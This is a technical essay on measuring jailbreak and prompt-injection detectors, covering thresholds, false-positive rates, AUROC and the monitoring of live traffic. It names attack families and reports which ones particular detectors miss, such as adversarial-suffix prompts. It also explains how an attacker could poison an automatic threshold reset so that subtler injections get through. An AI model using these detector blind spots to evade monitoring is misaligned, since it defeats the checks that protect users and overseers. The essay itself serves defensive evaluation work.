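With only 200 threshold-setting prompts, some of the excess could be due to chance. The choice of those prompts gives the FPR a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and the choice of the 500 test prompts adds about 1.0, for a combined standard deviation of about 1.8. The researchers calculate that if both sets came from the same source, the measured FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. Sixteen of the 20 rates on ToxicChat are above that level. The three between 5% and 9% could be due to chance.

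The researchers also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample. The FPRs were still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

Mislabelled attacks are another possible cause. If some of the "benign" WildChat prompts are really jailbreaks, flagging them is correct but counts as a false alarm. Removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers barely changed the results, but this rules out only the obvious cases. WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, so subtler jailbreaks may remain.

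The FPRs of MTK and the probe rose partly because 300 of their 800 benign reference prompts come from Dolly. The researchers kept those exact prompts out of the threshold-setting data, but the Dolly prompts that remained resemble them, so this is a milder form of the mistake of setting a threshold on training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity has no reference prompts and its FPR still rose to between 12.2% and 17.4%.

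Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. A team whose chatbot has no traffic yet should therefore set its threshold on public chat logs rather than on curated instructions like Dolly's. For an agent that reads tool outputs, chat logs may be just as unsuitable as Dolly.

Even real chat logs can differ from a company's own traffic. Two of the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but their refusal rates in production were 0.073% and 0.038%. The second rate is about half the first, but the two systems guarded different Claude models, so their traffic may also have differed.

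### What the right threshold reveals

When the researchers in *Beyond AUROC* set MTK's threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead, its FPR on 500 others was between 3.2% and 5.4%. That repaired the false-alarm rate but exposed large gaps in recall. The table shows five of the twelve attack families, with AUROC first and recall second:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
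|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template with an adversarial suffix) | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu (translated requests) | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack (requests split into parts) | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
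| PAIR (prompts refined by a model) | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

With Mistral, MTK has an average recall of 60.8%, but it catches barely a tenth of the adversarial prompts in each of two families. The families it detects poorly also differ from model to model, so testing it on one model doesn't reliably predict its performance on another.

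With Llama-2, MTK catches 11.4% of SAA prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. On 500 benign prompts, those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. Most SAA prompts score within a narrow band just below the threshold that gives the 5.4% FPR, so using a different sample of prompts to set the threshold could change the recall for this family considerably. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.942 would give a recall of about 73% at that FPR, rather than 11.4%.

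One reason for a narrow band could be that the published SAA prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. The researchers therefore built 850 SAA prompts, each with a different request. MTK caught 11.2% of them with Llama-2, 0.7% with Llama-3 and 1.8% with Vicuna, so the gap was not specific to one request. When they removed the suffixes, recall rose to 93.5% with Llama-2 and 96.9% with Llama-3, but only to 6.7% with Vicuna. The suffix therefore causes most of MTK's misses on the two Llama models, but something else must cause most of them on Vicuna.

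Other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a recall under 20%.

At an FPR of 1%, the highest average recall of any internal detector was 41.6%, from the linear probe with Llama-3. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. The internal detectors caught at most 9.8% of SAA prompts. Windowed perplexity caught all of them with three models and 25.2% with Vicuna, although its average recall over all families never exceeded 17.1%. Windowed perplexity might be worth running alongside an internal detector, but two detectors with an FPR of 1% each can have a combined FPR of up to 2%, so each would need a stricter threshold to stay within 1%.

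#### Changing the reference prompts

A threshold also depends on the reference data used to compute the scores. When the researchers redrew only MTK's reference bank and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's recall on SAA with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The AUROC over all attacks changed much less.

The random seeds in MTK's public release look favourable. By average AUROC, the released seed ranked second among 50 runs with Llama-2 and first with each of the other three models. The researchers draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds, but four arbitrary seeds would almost never rank that high. A typical seed would probably do somewhat worse than the released ones.

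To test the effect of the reference bank directly, the researchers replaced 200 of its 800 malicious prompts with SAA-like prompts that did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold for a 5% FPR each time. The table gives recall on SAA, then average recall on the other eleven families:

| Reference bank | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
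|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-like replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

Adding examples of an attack greatly improved detection of that attack on three models, but somewhat reduced detection of the other families. With Mistral, it lowered recall on SAA and nearly eliminated recall on the other families. This makes sense because MTK flags prompts whose pattern differs from that of benign prompts in any direction, and adding SAA-like reference prompts can make an SAA prompt's pattern either more or less unusual. After any such update, a team needs to set the threshold again and retest every attack family, not only the one it wanted to catch.

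The attacks are published prompts that nobody adapted to the detectors, so recall against a determined attacker could be lower. Recall is measured over all attack prompts, whether or not they produced anything harmful. The researchers adapted GradSafe themselves for models other than Llama-2, and HiddenDetect for every model, so the figures don't rank the original methods. The failure of the Dolly threshold shows what happens when someone sets a threshold on curated prompts, but it doesn't prove that MTK's developers made that mistake. They also describe using ToxicChat prompts, and their public code lacks the step that sets the threshold.

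### Leaving out a whole dataset

*Beyond AUROC* tested the same detectors on different traffic. Fomin instead retrained the detector, a linear probe on a model's activations, each time leaving out one whole dataset and testing on it. The collection has about 105,000 prompts across 18 datasets.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation mixes all the datasets, trains on four fifths of the prompts and tests on the remaining fifth, so every test prompt has relatives in the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gave an AUROC of 0.996. With each dataset left out in turn, the AUROC was 0.912. The three other models in the full comparison showed the same pattern:

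| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier, using activations from the same layer as the probe, identified the source dataset with 89.1% accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that identify them. Their effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7.

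The Enron emails show what this means for false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, a probe that had trained on Enron emails flagged 0.8% of other Enron emails. A probe that had never seen the dataset flagged 17.4%. The rate varied widely among the benign datasets when each was left out:

| Benign dataset left out | FPR at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% |
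| Enron emails | 17.4% |

A team that checked such a probe only on Dolly would conclude that 0.5 is a very safe threshold. If the team's agent then read email, the probe would flag more than one message in six.

The AUROC of 0.912 pools the scores of all the retrained probes, so it doesn't measure ranking alone. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, its benign prompts can outrank the other's attacks, even if each probe separates its own dataset well. Pooling probably makes little difference in cross-validation, where the five probes see nearly the same data. Part of the drop may therefore come from shifts in all of a probe's scores, which a new threshold could correct. But weak ranking contributes too, since the AUROC within single mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

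The threshold with the best F1 also varied. It was 0.01 for the BIPIA and deepset datasets and 0.73 for jayavibhav, a set of injection prompts named after its uploader. These thresholds come from separately trained probes, and F1 depends on the share of attacks. BIPIA's very low threshold is unsurprising because 95% of its prompts in this collection are attacks, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.98. Comparing deepset, with 37% attacks, and jayavibhav, with 50%, is more informative. Using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by 8 points on deepset but by less than 1 on jayavibhav. This suggests that deepset needed a much lower threshold, while jayavibhav had little need for one as high as 0.73.

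#### A check before launch

A team can apply the same idea to thresholds without retraining anything. It leaves out one benign source at a time, sets the threshold on the others, and records the FPR on the source it left out. The worst of these rates is a more realistic estimate of the FPR on a new kind of traffic than the FPR on a random split of mixed data. Kramár and colleagues took a related precaution with their probes for Gemini. They chose thresholds on data with a different distribution from the test data, and included kinds of traffic in the test that they hadn't used for training or setting thresholds.

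If the rates differ too much, the simplest remedy is to use the highest threshold that any source needs. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that attacks have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary inputs need a threshold of 2.33 for a 1% FPR, and inputs with scores 0.5 higher need 2.83. Using 2.83 for everything keeps both FPRs at or below 1% but lowers recall from 75% to 57%. If the source of each text is known, such as an email or a web page, a product can keep 2.33 for the ordinary source and use 2.83 only for the other. Attackers may then prefer the source with the higher threshold, because more attacks get through there.

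These remedies work only if each source has a usable threshold. Some hard-benign inputs, such as those that Shire and Kim tested, may not have one.

### Monitoring and resetting a live threshold

No test before launch covers every later change in the traffic, so a team has to keep measuring:

1. Start with a shadow deployment.
2. Log each input's score and source, along with the version of the detector and its reference data.
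3. Have people label the flagged inputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones.
4. Calculate the realized FPR, overall and for each source.
5. If it has left the budget by more than chance can explain, set a new threshold on recent benign inputs.
6. Test the new threshold on labelled inputs that played no part in setting it.

#### What the labels can show

Suppose the email company's detector flags 200 of the day's 100,000 tool outputs, and reviewers find 80 injections and 120 false alarms. Nearly all the traffic is benign, so the FPR is about 120 / 99,900, or 0.12%. The budget of 0.1% allows about 100 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 10 if they are independent. A day with 120 or more would happen by chance about once a month. Seven days with 120 each would produce 840 false alarms instead of 700, which is more than five standard deviations too many. Repeated outputs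 from one template make the count vary more, so the company should group near-duplicates before concluding that the detector is over budget.

Flagged inputs alone don't show how many attacks the detector missed. If reviewers label a random 1% of the unflagged inputs and find one injection, the natural estimate is 100 missed injections. With 80 caught, that gives a recall of 80 / 180, or 44%. But one find is compatible with about 3 to 560 missed injections, so recall could be anywhere from 13% to 97%.

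Labelling more of the inputs that score just below the threshold makes better use of the reviewers' time, provided that each label is weighted by one divided by its input's chance of selection. An attack found in a 50% sample then counts as two, and one found in a 1% sample counts as 100. The sample will still miss most attacks with very low scores. Planting test attacks in the traffic measures recall better, but only for the kinds of attack that the team thinks of.

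*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Korlakai Vinayak, 2024) uses this weighting to update a threshold after each input. Its system separates normal inputs from outliers, and an expert labels every input that the system treats as an outlier and a random share of the rest. The system then picks the loosest threshold whose estimated error rate, plus a safety margin, stays under a cap. The margin has to hold for every threshold and at every time simultaneously, because the system checks the estimate repeatedly and each threshold affects which inputs get labeled. An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow.

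The paper uses "false positive" to mean an outlier that the system accepts as normal, which corresponds to a missed attack. Its guarantee therefore limits missed attacks, but not the number of human reviews. The guarantee also takes a long time to establish when outliers are rare. One simulation used 20% outliers, and by the paper's formula, a stream with 0.1% outliers would need at least 200 times as many inputs before the system could rely on its threshold. Limiting false alarms with the same kind of estimate is much faster because benign inputs are plentiful.

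The guarantee assumes the traffic stays the same. For traffic that changes, Vishwakarma and colleagues use only a window of recent labels. A shorter window drops outdated labels sooner but leaves fewer labels, which widens the margin. A later system, *ASAT* (2025), updates the scoring function as well as the threshold. It assumes the experts' labels are correct and leaves a full analysis of changing traffic to future work. A team can use either method as a guide, but can't rely on its guarantee while the traffic is changing.

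#### New kinds of attack

The FPR doesn't change when only the attacks change, so a detector can stay within its FPR budget while recall collapses. *Confidently Wrong* studies such misses at fixed thresholds. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* proposes a separate monitor, Persist-3, which looks for attacks unlike any known method. For each prompt, Persist-3 measures how unusual the model's internal representation would be under each known attack method. It averages these measurements over the last ten prompts and keeps the average for the method that fits best. If even that method fits badly for three steps in a row, Persist-3 raises an alarm, and the system escalates every further prompt in the stream.

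Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unseen methods. An alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but old evidence can still affect it after an attacker switches methods. Adding either monitor to MTK or Prompt Guard 2 intercepted another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that originally succeeded. Both monitors assume a stream of attack prompts, so they probably suit a suspicious account better than general traffic, where most prompts are harmless.

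#### Keeping attacks out of the new threshold

When a team resets its threshold on recent traffic, some of the supposedly benign inputs will be attacks that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, calculate how much this matters. Let n₀ be the number of benign inputs, n₁ the number of unnoticed attacks, and q the expected share of those attacks that score at or below the new threshold. Then

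expected FPR ≤ α − n₁ / (n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − q)

In the email company example, 80 of the day's 100 injections score above the threshold, so q is 0.2 and the limit is 0.1% − 0.1% × 0.8 = 0.02%, the same FPR as before. If all the unnoticed attacks had low scores instead, q would be 1 and the limit would be barely above 0.1%. A few unnoticed attacks can therefore make a threshold much too strict, but only slightly too loose.

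Deleting the highest-scoring outputs because they are presumed to be attacks causes the opposite error. Suppose the top 200 outputs contain 85 injections and 115 benign outputs. If the company deletes all 200 and sets the threshold on the rest, the 115 deleted benign outputs and about 98 others will score above the threshold. The FPR is then about 0.21%, twice the budget.

Bashari and colleagues recommend labelling the highest scores and removing only the confirmed attacks. Here the company's staff would label the top 200 in one day and remove the 85 injections. The new threshold is the 99th-highest score among the remaining outputs, and the FPR returns to about 0.1%. Staff need to label at least every output that scores above the new threshold, because any attack they miss there would still raise it. In experiments on nine datasets, none of them about prompts, leaving the contamination in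 place made detection too conservative, and the labelling method recovered much of the lost recall without exceeding the FPR cap in practice.

The analysis assumes that the contamination is accidental. If a system resets its threshold automatically on unlabelled traffic, an attacker can send a few hundred crude injections with very high scores. The system counts them as benign and raises its threshold, and a subtler attack can then pass. Similarly, if a team labels everything that passed the detector as benign and retrains on it, the detector learns to give low scores to the attacks it missed. Unchecked inputs should therefore stay out of the benign training set, and an automatic reset should wait until someone has checked the highest-scoring inputs.

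## Measures that need no threshold, and what they leave out

AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's scores, so computing it requires no threshold. The same is true of the area under the precision-recall curve, and of partial AUROC, which covers only low false-positive rates (FPRs). Recall at a fixed FPR needs a threshold, but each detector gets its own. All four measures therefore avoid the distortion that a shared threshold of 0.5 causes, but which detector is best can still depend on the measure used.

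### What happens when every score is squared

Take again three attacks that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign inputs that score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Squaring the scores lowers them but keeps them in the same order:

| | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.81, 0.49, 0.16 |
| Benign inputs | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.64, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
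| F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Recall at 25% FPR | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the squared scores look much worse because the second attack now falls just below it. AUROC stays the same, since attacks still outrank benign inputs in 10 of the 12 pairs. An FPR of 25% allows one false alarm, so the threshold goes at the second-highest benign score. That score is 0.3 before squaring and 0.09 after, and all three attacks score above it in both cases.

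Applying any other strictly increasing function to the scores, such as temperature scaling or the constant shift between detectors A and B, also leaves AUROC and recall at a fixed FPR unchanged. Rounding the scores can change both because it creates ties.

### Which measures change with the base rate

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. A common estimate of the area under it, average precision, averages the precision measured as each attack is first flagged when the threshold is lowered. In the example, the attacks scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 rank first, third and fourth among all inputs, so the precision values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. Their average is 0.81, whether or not the scores are squared.

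Now suppose there is ten times as much benign traffic, with each benign score occurring ten times. The FPR at every threshold stays the same, and so do AUROC and recall at 25% FPR. But the three precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and their average drops to 0.47.

| | Changes with the base rate | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a threshold on the score scale | precision, F1, macro-F1, accuracy | recall, FPR, balanced accuracy, Youden's index |
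| Depends only on the ranking | precision-recall area | AUROC, partial AUROC, recall at a fixed FPR |

A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, but its precision-recall area equals the share of attacks in the test set. Precision-recall areas from test sets with different shares of attacks are therefore not comparable. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a simple detector based on word frequencies had a precision-recall area of 0.954 on a test set with 73% attacks and 0.908 on a balanced one. Its AUROC was higher on the balanced set, at 0.923 compared with 0.896.

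A team that uses the area under the precision-recall curve should recompute it for the base rate of its own traffic. When attacks are rare, this area depends mostly on how the detector performs at low false-positive rates. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 10% has a precision of only 1%, so the part of the curve with false-positive rates that high adds almost nothing to the area.

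### Three detectors with the same AUROC

AUROC equals a detector's average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates up to 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, so a detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch nothing at an FPR of 1%. Above 0.99, AUROC does guarantee some recall. If no scores tie,

recall at α ≥ (AUROC − (1 − α)) / α

An AUROC of 0.998 therefore implies a recall of at least 80% at 1% FPR, but it guarantees nothing at 0.1%.

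The two-normal model shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that attack scores and benign scores each follow a normal distribution. Let a be the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the attack scores, and let b be the benign standard deviation divided by the attack one. Then

AUROC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

recall = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(FPR))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The three detectors below all have an AUROC of 0.921:

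| b | a | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 30% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.1% | 7% | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% | 37% | 76% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 51% | 66% | 83% | 91% |

The first detector's benign scores have twice the standard deviation of its attack scores. To hold the FPR at 1%, its threshold has to be 2.33 benign standard deviations above the benign mean, which equals 4.65 attack standard deviations. The mean attack score is only 3.16 attack standard deviations above the benign mean, so most attacks score below the threshold. At an FPR of 30%, the same detector catches more attacks than the other two, and in the AUROC this advantage fully offsets its disadvantage at low FPRs.

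Real scores are messier than this. A detector can have a high AUROC and still almost always miss one family of attacks, as MTK's results on SAA prompts showed.

#### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC averages recall only over false-positive rates from zero to some limit. If the limit allows k false alarms on the test set, we can calculate partial AUROC by finding the share of attacks that score above each of the k highest benign scores, then averaging those k shares. With a limit of 1%, the three detectors have partial AUROCs of about 3%, 26% and 60%.

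The Python library scikit-learn rescales partial AUROC so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, which turns the three values into 0.51, 0.63 and 0.80. A paper that reports partial AUROC therefore has to state both the limit and the scale.

### From membership inference to prompt injection

Researchers studying membership inference, another security problem, dropped AUROC as their main measure several years earlier. A membership-inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, so a false positive is a record it wrongly identifies as training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2021) objected that earlier papers reported results equivalent to false-positive rates (FPRs) of 3% to 40%, too high to matter in practice. At an FPR of 0.1%, the established LOSS attack identified 0% of the training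 records, while guessing would have identified 0.1%.

The paper recommends plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, optionally, giving recall at one low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) quotes Carlini and colleagues' observation that false-positive rates above 50% account for more than half of an attack's AUROC.

Later papers also report recall at low false-positive rates. *ReCaLL* (2024), a paper on the training data of language models, reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate alongside AUROC. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares its attack with a baseline on a set of images. Both have an AUROC of about 0.81, but the baseline has much lower recall at very low false-positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* found one method clearly ahead at low false-positive rates, while the AUROC results were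 inconclusive.

The argument applies only partly to prompt detectors. An attacker who identifies 3% of the training records with near certainty has breached those people's privacy, so an attack with low recall can still succeed. But a detector that catches only 3% of injections is nearly useless, even if it raises very few false alarms.

#### PromptShield and the first PromptGuard

In January 2025, Jacob and colleagues proposed setting a separate threshold for each prompt-injection detector at a target FPR, and believed they were the first to do so. They don't cite the membership-inference work. They argue from the base rate that false alarms matter more than the usual threshold allows for, because most traffic is harmless. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), co-written by two of the same researchers, Zhanhao Hu and David Wagner, is a closer precedent and also stressed low false-positive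 rates.

They tested detectors on about 24,000 inputs, a mix of chatbot requests, application prompts and injections. Their case study was Meta's original PromptGuard, which caught 22.8% of the injections at a threshold of 0.5, with an FPR of 2.9%. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 12.8%. Meta had reported a recall of 71% at the same FPR.

The two figures come from different data, so they don't show that Meta's was wrong. The definitions of an attack may also differ. PromptGuard had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and Jacob and colleagues used the jailbreak score because its developers' answers suggested that it was closer to what the paper calls an injection. Meta has since released Prompt Guard 2, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a developer's figure at 1% FPR may be a poor guide to performance on another team's traffic.

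The table gives results for two existing detectors and for four models that Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned on their own data:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
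| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

The Llama version is best on every measure, but the ranking of the other classifiers depends on the measure. PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer injections at 1% FPR. The DeBERTa and FLAN-T5-base versions have almost equal AUROCs, but their detection rates at 1% FPR differ by 27 points.

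### The best ranker and the best detector at 1%

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026) looked for such reversals on several kinds of traffic. It trained its detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets and tested them on four sets:

- 149 further prompts from the same three datasets.
- Harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca.
- Injections with hard-benign prompts from NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.
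- Qualifire's prompt-injection benchmark.

The simplest detector applies logistic regression to TF-IDF features, which measure how often words and word pairs occur. Another uses sentence embeddings, and two are fine-tuned classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The last adds hand-written rules to RoBERTa's output, for example whether a prompt tells the model to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers repeated the training on three random splits. Each cell gives the average AUROC, then the average recall at 1% FPR:

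| Detector | Same datasets (40 benign) | HarmBench and Alpaca (384 benign) | Hard-benign (339 benign) | Qualifire (1,993 benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.896 / 27.6% | 0.673 / 11.1% | 0.923 / 23.2% | 0.743 / 3.8% |
| Embeddings | 0.933 / 50.8% | 0.828 / 18.7% | 0.647 / 1.4% | 0.803 / 6.3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.982 / 55.1% | 0.868 / 43.6% | 0.834 / 11.1% | 0.840 / 10.0% |
| RoBERTa with rules | 0.983 / 56.3% | 0.867 / 45.6% | 0.762 / 27.9% | 0.812 / 11.8% |
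| DeBERTa | 0.986 / 74.4% | 0.854 / 33.7% | 0.878 / 35.2% | 0.815 / 9.8% |

On the hard-benign set, TF-IDF ranks the prompts best, but DeBERTa catches more attacks at 1% FPR. The 12-point gap between their average recalls could easily be chance, because the standard deviation over the three splits is 19 points for DeBERTa and 9 for TF-IDF. DeBERTa's recall varied especially widely on this set. At 5% FPR it averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 37 points, so at least one of the three training runs caught less than 40% of the attacks.

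The evidence for the rules' effect on the same set is somewhat stronger. The rules lowered RoBERTa's average AUROC from 0.834 to 0.762, so someone choosing by AUROC would have left them out, but they raised its recall at 1% FPR from 11.1% to 27.9%. The standard deviation of that recall was 11 points without the rules and 4 with them.

The study also tested LLM Guard, an existing tool built on ProtectAI v2. At 5% FPR, it caught 33.3% of the attacks in Qualifire's benchmark, more than the study's own detectors in that comparison, but only 0.3% of the attacks in the hard-benign set.

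The researchers suspect that poor score calibration explains why detectors with a decent AUROC fail at strict false-positive rates, although they didn't measure calibration. Calibration can't explain the recall figures in the table, which come from each detector's own ROC curve on the test set. Temperature scaling, the remedy the paper suggests trying, leaves that curve unchanged. Recall is low at 1% FPR because a few benign prompts score higher than most of the attacks, so the fault is in the ranking. Calibration could matter for the study's macro-F1 results, because those use a threshold carried over from other data.

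### When a detector's scores take few values

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a judge that reads an agent's tool calls and tool outputs and returns a confidence score, from 0 to 1, that they depart from the user's request. An older version of the page, on a site OpenAI has since replaced, reports a test on 500 misaligned and 500 harmless agent traces. The judge had its lowest AUROC, 0.943, with the model gpt-4.1-nano, and its recall was 0 at 1% FPR. The next-lowest AUROC was 0.993, with gpt-4.1-mini, and recall at the same FPR was 98.6%.

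Coarse scores are the likely reason for the zero. The same table gives gpt-4.1-nano a precision of 98.2% at 80% recall. With equal numbers of both kinds of trace, that corresponds to an FPR of

0.80 × (1 − 0.982) / 0.982 = 1.5%

So recall rises from zero at five false alarms to about 80% at seven. Some 400 attacks probably share the top score with about seven benign traces. If every score were different, those attacks would all have to fall in the narrow gap between the sixth- and eighth-highest benign scores, which is much less likely. If so many traces do share the top score, a threshold can only flag all of them, which exceeds 1% FPR, or none.

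AUROC hides this because it counts each tie as half a win, which amounts to joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines. On the line for this group, recall at 1% FPR is about 55%, but the judge could achieve that recall only by breaking ties at random.

A newer version of the page uses a different test, with 1,486 misaligned traces and only 97 harmless ones. One false alarm in 97 is already 1.03%, so recall at 1% FPR here means recall with no false alarms at all. OpenAI lists four models:

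| Model | AUROC | Precision at 80%, 90% and 95% recall | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9931 | 0.9992 | 58.5% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.9865 | 0.9986 | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.9794 | 0.9973 | 0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.9536 | 0.9951 | 0% |

Each model has the same precision at all three recall levels, which is what would happen if one threshold served for all three. The figures for gpt-4.1 exactly match a case in which it gives the same top score to all 1,486 misaligned traces and to 4 of the 97 harmless ones. Its precision would then be 1,486 / 1,490 = 0.9973, and its AUROC would be (93 + ½ × 4) / 97 = 0.9794.

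On that reading, a model with a listed recall of zero catches every attack at an FPR of 4.1%. Coarse scores and the small number of harmless traces both contribute to the zero recall. With four false alarms in 97 harmless traces, the true FPR could be from about 1% to 10%. The figures also don't show whether finer scores would help, since those four traces might still rank above most of the attacks.

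### Objections to recall at a fixed FPR

The choice of benign inputs can decide which detector looks better. Jacob and colleagues trained a second version of their Llama detector without chatbot requests. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.998. With thresholds set for a 0.05% FPR on application prompts, the second version caught 70.9% of injections and the original 53.7%. But at the same thresholds, the second version wrongly flagged 0.32% of chatbot requests, compared with 0.06% for the original. The second version would suit an application that never receives chat, and the original would suit a model provider that screens everything.

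AUROC also depends on the benign inputs. In the study above, TF-IDF's AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.923 across datasets, although the attacks also differed between them. A paper therefore has to name its benign inputs whichever measure it reports.

Sampling noise is a more serious problem. For the detector with b = 1 in the two-normal example, raising FPR by 0.1 percentage points near 1% raises recall by about 1.4 points. With 200 attacks and 200 benign inputs, recall at 1% FPR has a standard deviation of about 10 points, while AUROC's is about 0.014. With 2,000 of each, these fall to about 3 points and 0.004. A test with 40 or 97 benign inputs can only measure recall with no false alarms, because a single false alarm puts the measured FPR above 1%.

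Jacob and colleagues found that the choice of training and validation data changed their detector's results, especially at extremely low false-positive rates (FPRs). They also accepted thresholds whose FPR was within 25% of the target, so a result labelled 1% FPR may have an actual FPR anywhere from 0.75% to 1.25%.

*LeakBoost* (2026), another membership-inference paper, argues that partial AUROC is more stable than recall at a single false-positive rate (FPR). That should hold when many attacks score close to the threshold, because a small change in the threshold then changes recall a lot but average recall over the FPR range much less. Partial AUROC helps less when benign inputs are scarce. With 200 benign inputs and an FPR limit of 1%, it depends on the two highest benign scores, and recall at 1% FPR depends on the third-highest, so a few unusual inputs can shift either measure.

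The false positive rate (FPR) at which detectors are compared is also a choice, and it can change which detector ranks higher. In the PromptShield table, FLAN-T5-base is 15 points ahead of FLAN-T5-large at 1% FPR and 6 points behind at 0.1%. InjecGuard is ahead of PromptGuard at 1%, behind at 0.1% and ahead again at 0.05%. Researchers who choose the rate after seeing the results can often find one that favours their own detector.

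The logarithmic ROC plot that Carlini and colleagues recommend makes such a choice visible. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of a linear axis, but half the width of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.01% to 100%.

### Choosing a measure

A team choosing a detector to deploy needs to know its recall at the FPR the team will accept, measured on benign inputs like the team's own. That FPR might be 0.1% for a detector that blocks requests. For a first stage that passes 10% of traffic to a second detector, the team needs recall at 10% FPR, where detectors may differ much less, as in the two-normal example. The test set should contain enough benign inputs that the accepted FPR allows at least ten or so false alarms.

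AUROC is more useful during development. It shows whether a detector has learned anything, and it can reveal a small improvement between two versions when there are too few benign inputs to measure recall at a 1% false positive rate. It is safest for comparing similar versions, whose ROC curves are likely to have similar shapes. If new training data changes how the detector scores unusual benign text, AUROC can rise while recall at the budgeted false positive rate falls.

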